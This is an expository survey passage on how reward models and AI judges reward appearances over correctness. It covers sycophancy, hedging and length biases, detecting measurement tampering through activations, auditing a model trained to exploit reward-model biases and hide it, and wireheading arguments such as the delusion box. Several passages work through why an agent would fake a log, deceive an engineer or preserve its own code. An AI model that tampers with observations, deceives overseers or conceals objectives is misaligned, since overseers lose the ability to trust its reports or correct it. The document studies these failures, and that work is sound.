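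A reward model can also receive the facts but be unable to interpret them. For example, the test restore might produce pages of technical output that a small model can't follow. To check whether this is the problem or the model has learned the wrong target, developers can train the same network on the same inputs, with labels that record whether each backup really worked. The outcome effect of this second model serves as a ceiling. Suppose the model trained on raters' verdicts has an outcome effect of 0.1. If the ceiling is 0.15, the network probably can't interpret the output. If the ceiling is 0.9, the network can learn to interpret it, and training on raters' verdicts led it to rely on something else. The training data for the ceiling must include plenty of mixed cases, or the network could do well by reading the log.

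### Polished answers that are wrong

Nearly all the published tests use written answers instead of backups. An answer "succeeds" if it is correct, and "looks good" if it has a feature that evaluators tend to like, such as length or confidence.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built the best-known set of such pairs, *RM-Bench*. They collected right and wrong answers to the same prompts and had GPT-4o produce each in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and other formatting. They then paired every right version with every wrong one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. The pairs fall into three groups, depending on whether style favours the right answer, the wrong answer or neither.

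In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the explanation wrong, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66, though the clause did not correct the error.

The model with the best average in 2024 chose the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. The last case compares R(1,0) with R(0,1), so a result below 50% means that style outweighed correctness in more than half the pairs. On mathematics, accuracy in this last case fell to 28.4%.

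Newer models can have the same problem if they learn from similar data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public set of preferences. It scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% on the same three groups. They cite earlier work in which people chose the longer answer in only 56% to 63% of pairs, but reward models turned this mild tendency into a strong one.

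They then reweighted the training pairs to reduce the influence of style. The three scores became 73.6%, 69.1% and 56.6%. The gap between the easiest and hardest groups shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles didn't improve either. The model had become less sensitive to style without getting better at recognising correct answers, and overall accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

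### Length, hedging and agreement

Developers have tried to remove such biases by selecting training data more carefully. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models at or near the top of a standard leaderboard and an older one based on the DeBERTa network.

Their length test used school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a small language model write a wrong answer and a right answer of similar length, then expand the right answer from about 170 words to about 480. In a second test, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers to multiple-choice questions. In a third, they added a user's suggestion to the question and measured how often the reward model favoured the suggestion when it was wrong.

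| Reward model | Short right answer beats wrong one | Long right answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
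| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The older model could not distinguish right from wrong answers when both were short, but it did well when the right answer was longer. All four newer models did worse when the right answer was long, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length bias. The test included no long wrong answers, so it cannot show whether the newer models would also give a wrong answer a lower score for padding, or whether the older one would score a long wrong answer above a short right one. The language model that expanded the answers may also have made some of them worse.

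The hedging test covers all four kinds of case. Skywork-Llama-8B led the leaderboard at the time, but on the mathematics questions it scored a hedged right answer above a confidently stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Raters' preference for directness is reasonable, since a confident right answer is more useful than a hesitant one, but it shouldn't be strong enough to put a wrong answer above a right one.

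Fein and colleagues largely removed this penalty by editing the models' internal activations, which reduced the average loss from hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, the benchmark behind the leaderboard, was 70.1% both before and after the edit, so that benchmark would not have revealed either the bias or its removal.

The test of agreement controls most directly for ignorance of the right answer, because it includes only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. The AllenAI model still favoured the user's wrong answer 58% of the time, which is hard to attribute to ignorance. The control is weaker for DeBERTa, because a model that guesses among four options will get a quarter of the questions right, and the test includes those questions too.

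Another test of agreement, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), used many answers per prompt so that the wording of any one would matter less. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had a higher average score for a significant portion of the prompts.

### AI judges of research

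AI models now often judge work directly, with no separate reward model. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 600 research ideas from published papers. Some rewrites changed only the style, by adding detail, grand claims or an emphasis on novelty. Others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw, and some did both.

Four general-purpose judges gave the stronger idea the higher score in 50.4% of pairs that differed in substance, and in 55.4% of pairs where the strong idea was plain and the weak one embellished. Ties count as failures, so 50% is not chance level. Individual judges differed widely. With no background reading, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the plain strong idea 94% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 1%.

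Ji and colleagues measured sensitivity to style by averaging how far each stylistic rewrite's score was from that of a neutral paraphrase. A judge can get a low value just by giving everything the same score. In one setting, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style sensitivity of just 0.078 but never scored the stronger idea higher.

A judge can also choose a plain right answer over a polished wrong one simply because it penalises polish. In one version, another language model warned the judge about each idea's style. Qwen3.5-4B then chose the plain strong idea over the embellished weak one every time. But in the setting where it also received related papers, it recognised differences in substance only 39% of the time, down from 84% without the warnings. It had probably learned from the warnings to mark down embellishment. R(1,0) − R(0,1) can therefore be large because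 the appearance effect is negative, even if the outcome effect is small. To detect this, an experiment also needs pairs in matching styles.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing the facts alone. The researchers took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and had a language model add one flaw to each, such as letting test data leak into training. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Judges saw the original and the altered design and picked the sounder one. Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both presentation orders for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Many easy pairs had been excluded from this set.

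The order in which two designs are shown should not affect which one a model prefers, so swapping them is a small test of whether it responds to appearances. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Scoring one design at a time removes the effect of order but is harder. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 scored the original above the altered version 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models also normally score answers separately, so the 68.8% figure is more relevant to training.

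The judges' written reasoning suggests that many mistakes were not due to ignorance. One judge noticed that the altered design leaked information, but preferred it because it disclosed the leak. Others treated extra detail or common practice as proof of rigour. When Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were told that one of the designs contained a planted flaw, both found it more often, and more often still when told the type of flaw. These results show that the first answers understated what the judges could detect. The judges may not have seen every flaw at first, though, because the hints may have helped them notice some they would otherwise have missed.

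The same weakness appears when AI models judge agents' work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's stated reasoning made judges accept more failed tasks, and that judges' ordinary accuracy did not predict how well they resisted such changes.

### What the tests leave out

The main tests cover different parts of the design.

| Test | Right, looks good | Right, looks bad | Wrong, looks good | Wrong, looks bad |
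|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Detailed or formatted | Short | Detailed or formatted | Short |
| Fein and colleagues, length | Long | Short | Not tested | Short |
| Fein and colleagues, hedging | Confident | Hedged | Confident | Hedged |
| Fein and colleagues, agreement | Agrees with user | Contradicts user | Agrees with user | Contradicts user |
| *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* | Not tested | Corrects user | Agrees with user | Not tested |
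| Ji and colleagues | Strong idea, embellished | Strong idea, plain | Weak idea, embellished | Weak idea, plain |
| Ebadian and colleagues | Original design | Not tested | Altered design | Not tested |

In all of these tests, the error is in the text that the reward model or judge receives, so a careful enough reader could find it. None of them reproduces the backups case, where the reward model has evidence that its raters lacked. They also don't train a comparison model on correct labels to show how well a reward model could do. The results show that features people like can outweigh correctness, which is reason to worry about facts hidden from raters, but they don't measure how a reward model treats those facts.

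Artificial cases can differ in ways the experimenter didn't intend. A wrong answer written by a language model on request may have an odd tone, and a reward model could respond to the tone instead of the error. Ebadian and colleagues rejected pairs with unnatural prose for this reason. A rewrite meant to change only the style can also alter the content. People who checked a sample of the rewritten research ideas found that about 93% kept the original substance, but only 87.5% did in the most heavily embellished group.

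Some features can't be separated from quality even in principle. A longer answer often contains more useful information, so *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate. A short solution to a mathematics problem may leave out steps a reader needs to check it. The appearance effect should therefore be zero for a misleading log, but not necessarily for length.

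Somebody also has to decide which answers are right. RM-Bench uses known solutions for mathematics, and people checked the factual answers in its chat section, but its programs only have to pass unit tests. In *Tampered ML*, reviewers agreed that the planted flaw was real and serious in an estimated 86% of pairs, but in only 66% of the reviewed pairs that the three strongest models in that comparison had all missed. Some of the models' apparent failures may therefore be reasonable disagreements about method.

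This matters most when a better-informed judge supplies the correct answers. Suppose an engineer inspects each backup, and a reward model matches her verdicts even when the log is misleading. The reward model clearly doesn't just follow the log, but it could still be predicting what she would conclude, as an evaluation simulator would. If she checks only that the database restores, both she and the reward model may approve a backup that restores but lacks the last hour of transactions. To find out whether the reward model tracks the state of the backup or her opinion of it, researchers would need cases where they know she is wrong.

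## Can a model's internal states show which of the two it tracks?

Researchers may not know of any backups that the engineer misjudged. A reward model that tracks the backups and one that predicts her opinion could then give the same scores on every backup they can check. But the two models would arrive at those scores differently, and developers can read a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In the easier version of this problem, researchers can run both models on backups where the scores disagree, but don't know which score is right. In the harder version, they have no backups where the scores disagree.

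### Measurements that agree and are wrong

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, published by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues in August 2023, was the first direct test of whether activations can help. Measurement tampering means making measurements show a good result that did not happen. Each example in the paper's four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the outcome, as they might when an AI's actions are simple enough for people to follow. In the untrusted set, they sometimes don't. An untrusted example where every measurement is good is called a real positive if the outcome is also good, and a fake positive if the outcome is bad.

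A detection technique can use all the texts and measurements, but not the true outcomes of untrusted examples. It has to give real positives higher scores than fake ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which has a simple meaning here:

AUROC = P(a random real positive scores higher than a random fake positive)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect technique scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the technique tends to get the ranking backwards. To get an upper bound on the score, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the true outcomes.

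One dataset turns the guarded diamond of Christiano and colleagues into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and then the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one real positive, the protector adds some shiny glass and the robber takes the glass, leaving the diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. The protector has also rewritten the code that reports the shine and prints the contents, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

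The researchers first trained a small language model to read such programs and predict the measurements. Like the predictor in the original vault, the model has to account for any tampering, so its activations may contain evidence of tampering.

### Four ways to look for the outcome

The most obvious technique is to fit a probe to the model's activations on the trusted examples, but the probe could learn either "the diamond is there" or "all the measurements are good", because in those examples both are true of exactly the same programs. The model certainly represents the measurements, because it learned to predict them.

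A second technique uses cases where tampering only partly succeeded. If measurements of a vault show an object as hard as a diamond but not as shiny, somebody has probably tampered with them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted examples, then used it to look for signs of tampering in examples where all the measurements looked good. This works if the model's internal states are similar when tampering fully succeeds and when it only partly succeeds.

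Another approach removes information about the measurements before fitting the probe. Take the average activations for untrusted examples where all the measurements are good, and subtract the average for the other untrusted examples. The result, d, is the direction in which the two groups differ. If n is d scaled to length 1, then each vector of activations z becomes

z′ = z − (z · n)n

A probe fitted to the trusted examples can then no longer use this direction, and may fall back on the outcome.

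A toy version with two numbers per example shows when this should work. The first number is 1 if the measurements are all good, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. A real positive is then (1, 1), a fake positive (1, 0) and an ordinary theft (0, 0). In the untrusted vault programs, four in five of the examples with good measurements are real, so d is (1, 0.8). After removing that direction, a real positive scores 0.16 on what is left, a theft 0 and a fake positive −0.62. A probe that learns from trusted examples to score real positives above thefts will therefore score fakes lowest. But if only one in a hundred good-looking examples were fake, a real positive would score just 0.007, and any noise would hide the difference between it and a theft. This fits Roger and colleagues' finding that the technique beat the others only when fakes were relatively common.

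The fourth technique, exclusion fine-tuning, changes how the model itself learns. The researchers trained it to predict every individual measurement, but left out some untrusted examples when training it to predict whether all the measurements would be good. They hoped that the model would base this overall prediction on the outcome, without learning that tampering can also produce good measurements.

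| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four techniques far above simple baselines and close to the ceiling |
| Stories | A fictional AI really made its target profit | What an auditor would find in three checks | Looking for inconsistency worked best, but far from the ceiling |
| Text | A text meets a condition that triggers edits to it | Three properties of the edited text | Looking for inconsistency beat the baselines, but not by enough to approach the ceiling |
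| Code | A function is correct | Five to ten tests | No technique closed much of the gap |

For the vault, Roger and colleagues list four techniques as close to the ceiling but write elsewhere that none was. In the stories, some probes fitted to trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so whatever they had learned from honest cases tended to give the wrong answer in dishonest ones.

The failure on code is only weak evidence against probing, because a probe cannot extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. The model was poor at predicting which tests a function would pass, and even training on the true outcomes did not make it good at recognising correct functions. The success on the vault does not show that the model represents the diamond. The researchers left out of the final test any program where the diamond was safe but somebody had tampered with a measurement, so a probe that detected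 tampering and had no information about the diamond could have scored just as well. Such a probe would still be good enough for developers who want to reject every plan that involves tampering.

The stories are limited in a different way, because GPT-4 decided both what the auditor would find and whether the AI had really made the money. A technique that did well might have been predicting GPT-4's judgement rather than what happened in the story.

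### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made sure that their models had the knowledge the probes were meant to find. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained Bob. On addition, for example, a model given the name Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Training each of 8 models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 quirky models.

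They then fitted probes to the activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are always the same on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn either, but they differ on Bob's. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. Probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer, presumably because those layers are closer to the output.

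The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

Share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

AUROC here is the chance that the probe scores a random true answer above a random false one. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. Developers would face a similar situation, since they can check only easy cases and want the truth about hard ones.

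When the researchers applied probes trained on Bob's answers to Alice's prompts, the probes did not simply follow the model's output either. The activations therefore seem to carry information about both the right answer and Bob's answer, whichever one the model is about to give.

They also tried to detect wrong answers without any examples of them. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts that produced an unusual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did worse on the question sets where the model had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, even though those prompts also contained Bob's name, which suggests that it wasn't just reacting to the name.

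This is the best evidence here that a model can represent the truth while giving a different answer, but the experiment's design made that result likely because the models had to keep the right answers available for Alice. A reward model trained throughout on raters who miss corrupt backups has no equivalent of Alice, so nothing in its training rewards keeping a representation of whether the backup works. The researchers had also adjusted the models only lightly, and when they let training change all the weights, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69%. The probe that caught sleeper agents but missed Wen and colleagues' model had a similar advantage.

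### Whose beliefs does a truth probe find?

All these probes learned from labelled examples, and for the hardest questions nobody has labels. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It looks for a probe that turns the two sets of activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that behave as the probabilities of opposite statements should. They should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The method therefore minimises

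[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

This search uses no human judgements, so human mistakes cannot bias it. Developers need a few labels afterwards to tell which end of the probe's scale means "true".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that properties other than truth also meet these conditions. The questions can be sorted into two groups in any way, such as by whether they mention cats. If h is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, a probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms exactly zero. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and which one the method finds depends on what stands out in the activations.

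Their experiments show that a probe can learn to detect something other than the truth. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. In many runs, the probe learned to detect the final word and was no better than chance at classifying the reviews. When the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's real sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, by explaining that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the probes gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies.

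Language models probably represent what many kinds of people believe, since this helps to predict what those people write. A person's beliefs are usually consistent, so a search for consistency could find them as easily as the truth. For the guarded diamond, a probe trained without human labels might therefore still act as a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem. They also concede that their probes may not have found Alice's beliefs, since a probe could have got the same results by checking whether the word for her opinion matched the proposed answer.

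This method had mixed results on the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues found that when its probes worked on Alice's prompts, they usually worked on Bob's too and rarely switched to Bob's answers. But the share of the gap they recovered fell from 54% to 15% when they were trained on all the data, which is supposed to be the advantage of not needing labels. For one model, varying how the questions were phrased reduced that share from 67% to about zero. Probes trained with labels were much less affected.

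But labels don't guarantee that a probe has learned a general notion of truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without the word "not". In some early layers, these probes got almost every negated statement wrong, although they worked in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes across statements about definitions, observable facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind of statement mostly worked on the others, but they failed on sycophantic lies. Training a model to be a chat assistant made its internal representation of sycophantic lying even less like the others. This is a serious weakness for this question, because flattery is one of the main cases where appearances differ from the facts.

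### Models with something to hide

Auditors can investigate a model's overall objective instead of testing for one fact at a time. In a 2025 auditing game, four teams examined a language model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal this. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

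They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate even when it doesn't belong there. They then rewarded it for acting on most of these biases, and finally trained it not to admit to this. The model also became more likely to exploit five biases it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked, not just a list of specific habits. After the final stage of training, it almost never confessed, even to an AI interrogator that already knew the secret.

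The model's activations still contained a clue. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. One feature became active when the model added a needless decimal point or a film recommendation, and also when it read the documents about reward models. The model apparently connected its behavior with what it had read about its evaluator. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who didn't know the secret might well have missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game of their own and don't know whether the feature would have helped.

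*Diff Mining* (2026) found traces of the same kind of training by comparing how strongly models favour each word before and after it. The words that stood out included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which each point to one of the biases, and "AI", which points to what the biases have in common.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. These activations replace some of the words in the oracle's prompt. The oracle learns from about a million examples, in which it works out what instructions a model had received, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words before or after a passage. The researchers tested it on models with secrets, a kind it had never seen in training. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating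 it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For models that followed a hidden instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong, don't indicate how sure they are, and don't explain how the model works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. If asked whether a backup works, such an oracle would recover the log from the activations and report what the log suggests, which a person could do by reading the log. One test avoids this problem by giving the model only the name of an invented person whose details it learned in training. Oracles for models with public weights named details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, and an oracle for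 Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. So oracles do read some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours. An AI investigator that could only talk to the models identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which generated many varied prompts and did not use activations, raised this above 50%. Among the tools that used activations, oracles did best. They raised success from 0% to 88% on one group of models that subtly argued against AI regulation. Activations may therefore be most useful where a model's ordinary conversation does not reveal the hidden behaviour. In both studies, researchers planted the behaviour with narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than something a model picks up gradually from its raters.

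### When choices reveal more than answers

Activations are not the only evidence of what a model represents. An agent that reports a backup as sound but makes a second copy anyway may have information that it left out of its report. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this idea into a test. They asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability p includes everything the model knows about the condition θ, then the diagnosis a should add nothing:

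P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p)

Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% probability of being ill. If the ones it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill much more often than the others in that group, its diagnoses reflect information that its stated probability does not.

The researchers tested four models on four medical tasks, and in all 16 combinations the diagnosis carried extra information. Adding it reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. A model's diagnosis could carry more information than its stated number without any concealment, because a single number may just be a rough summary of what the model has worked out. Yamin and colleagues point out that the test could miss a model that misreported its beliefs and chose its actions to match.

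Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, including requests for probabilities, decisions and bets. They treated every answer as a noisy sign of one underlying belief about the case. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, typically ranking 80% to 95% of pairs correctly. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

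Capable models seem to act on something like a stable belief about each case, but these tests cannot show what the belief is about. A model that estimates whether an engineer would approve a backup could be just as consistent as one that estimates whether the backup works.

### Is the truth represented, or is it used?

Even a perfect probe for the truth would leave open what a reward model's scores depend on. The reward model for backups might represent whether the database restores because that helped it learn to read the technical output, and then base its score entirely on the log. Let y and a be numbers in its activations that indicate whether the backup works and whether the log looks good, and suppose the score is

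R = 0 × y + 1 × a

A probe could read y without error even if the model tracked only appearances. The quirky models are a real example, since they represented the right answer but gave Bob's answer.

Researchers can find out what the score depends on only by changing the activations and checking whether the score changes. This is the test for outcome and appearance effects, applied inside the network. In the example, changing y alone has no effect on the score, while changing a alone has the full effect. Nanda and colleagues intervened in a similar way on Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

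Without such a test, a probe's accuracy can mislead. Mallen and colleagues compared different ways of fitting probes and found that altering the activations along some directions changed the model's answers far more than along others, even though the probes were similarly accurate. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) derived directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation from pairs of ordinary sentences, and each direction correctly classified all 20 pairs held back for testing. This shows that a model can distinguish sentences about deception from other sentences, but not that it uses this distinction when it cheats on a coding task.

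Interventions can also solve the harder version of the problem, in which researchers never see a labelled example where two classifiers differ. Researchers trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to recognise people's professions from texts in which each profession always went with the same gender. On balanced texts, where profession and gender varied independently, the classifier was right about the profession only 62% of the time, while its answers matched gender 87% of the time. Using only the original texts, the researchers found the 67 internal features that most affected its answers and judged that 55 of them were about gender. Switching those off raised accuracy on professions to 89%, and retraining the last layer as well raised it to 93%, the same as training on balanced texts.

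This worked because people can easily recognise a feature for words like "she". It would be much harder to distinguish a feature for "true" from one for "what experts believe", since the same sentences would activate both. Tampering may be an easier case. A model that predicts what the camera will show has to represent the camera, whatever happens to the diamond. Researchers could check whether the model's answer depends on that representation of the camera.

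*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tries to measure three things separately, with a probe for each: whether the model considers a solution correct, whether it expects the solution to pass a flawed evaluator, and its reasoning about how to exploit the flaw. The paper aims to follow all three through training and to intervene on them.

Developers can already intervene to reduce unwanted behaviour without knowing what it is aimed at. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, from normal behaviour. Limiting activations along this direction when they passed a threshold reduced hacking. The direction came from coding tasks but also worked on tasks in ordinary language,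 so it probably doesn't just represent a habit specific to code. It could still represent pleasing the evaluator, taking the easy route or anything else that usually accompanies hacking.

Interventions can also mislead. A large change may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and a direction for "the backup works" may also carry information about the log. Researchers can reduce both problems by copying the relevant activations from a real case, here one where the backup works and the log is the same. If the score doesn't change, the network may still hold the same information somewhere else.

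Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from inside a model will need support from its behaviour to convince people. Interventions on the model's internals can supply some of that support. For example, if changing how a reward model represents the log makes it approve a corrupt backup, even people who don't trust the probe can see the change in the score.

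## Why would valuing observations lead an AI to tamper with them?

A donor who valued only a good report would bribe the inspector instead of paying for repairs. An agent scored on a backup log faces the same choice. Suppose the agent values a log that shows success at 1 point. A proper backup works 80% of the time and takes effort worth 0.1 points, while faking a successful entry in the log always works and takes effort worth 0.02. The agent edits the log because it expects 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 points from doing so and only 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a proper backup.

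Even an agent with no liking for deception would tamper with an observation if it valued that observation, could control it more easily than it could achieve the outcome, and planned well enough to notice this.

If an inspector catches edits with probability d, and a caught edit scores −1 instead of 1, editing is worth 0.98 − 2d. Doing the backup properly is then better once d is above 14%. But the inspector's verdict is also an observation, so an agent that could mislead the inspector would have the same reason to do so.

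A person can serve as the sensor instead of a log. If the agent's score depends on whether an engineer believes that the backup works, telling her that it does may be the easiest option. Deceiving her is then equivalent to editing the log. Unlike a log, people can ask questions and become suspicious, but they can also be tired, trusting or easy to flatter. The agent that hid its failed CUDA installation, a case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, shows that training can favour such deception even if no agent plans it.

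### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalised the argument mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They studied idealised agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. They added a "delusion box", a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent writes this program, so it can turn any observation into any other.

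An agent that maximises reward can use the box to replace its reward signal with a constant 1, the highest possible value. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

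P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, it is enough for the agent to be 67% sure that the box exists, and if honest work earns 0.9, 91% is enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is sure enough.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box too. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, and can use the box to produce those observations faster than it can reach the goal. The other tries to predict its observations, and can use the box to make them completely predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it produces itself. Ring and Orseau call these results arguments rather than proofs.

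A reward-maximising agent can remain active after securing perfect reward, because it only has to replace the reward part of its observations and can stay fully informed about everything else. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that could alter the agent's code. Once the agent has the box, such an alteration is the main thing that could end its perfect rewards. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent that cares only about keeping its own code intact.

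*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed testing the idea on real learning systems. Researchers can attach a delusion box to any simulated environment, but a more realistic test would use a detailed physics simulation in which an agent could distort what it sees by altering the light around it.

### Treating reward as evidence

Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an agent should treat its observations as evidence about what to value. His agent starts out unsure which utility function is correct, and chooses the action a with the highest value of

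Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

Here h is a possible history of actions and observations, U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given that history. If people press a reward button whenever the village's water is clean, each press raises the probability of utility functions that value clean water. If the agent presses the button itself, it should learn nothing about what people want.

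*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward ř, which the environment produces, from the reward the agent sees, r = d(ř), where d is whatever distortion is in place. With no distortion, d(ř) = ř. If the agent has arranged for d always to give 1, it would see a 1 whichever utility function was correct, so seeing a 1 should not change the probabilities it assigns to the possible utility functions.

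Designers have to supply the rule for P(U | h), and an agent may be able to exploit a flawed rule. Suppose an agent thinks two utility functions are equally likely, one easy to satisfy and one hard. It can achieve a value of 1 under the easy one and 0.5 under the hard one, for an average of 0.75. If the rule counts every button press as evidence for the easy function, no matter who pressed the button, the agent could tamper with the evidence about its goal, rather than with a reward, by pressing the button itself. That could raise the easy function's probability to 90% and the agent's expected value to 0.95.

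### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the states of that model. The utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

where q is the learned model and z is a possible sequence of its hidden states. This is close to the formula that Wentworth later used for human values. Hibbard's own example is his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are. He would therefore avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing.

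To show that an artificial agent could do the same, Hibbard describes a tiny world with three on-off variables. They normally run through a cycle of seven states, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one variable takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a point for correctly guessing the third, which it can work out from its recent observations. It can also overwrite its own observations, but it chooses not to, because it would then miss the irregular steps and its guesses would gradually become no better than chance.

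Hibbard demonstrates this by example but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The reasoning also assumes that the world is somewhat unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the right model would gain nothing from further observations, so it would have no need to keep them accurate.

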